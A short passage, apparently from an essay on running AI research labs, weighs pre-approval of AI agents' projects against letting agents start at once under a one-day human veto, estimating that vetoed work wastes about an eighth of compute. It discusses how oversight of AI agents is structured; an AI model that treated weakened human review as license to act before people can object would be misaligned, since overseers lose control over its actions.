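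The order also changes if people are good at recognising bad proposals, because their selection then adds value and may justify some waiting. A laboratory could avoid most of the waiting by letting agents start at once and giving people a day to veto each project. If people veto one project in eight, as in the earlier example, and the agents finish those projects before the veto, the laboratory wastes about an eighth of its compute instead of losing more than half of its potential output. This works only for projects that can safely run to the end before anyone objects.
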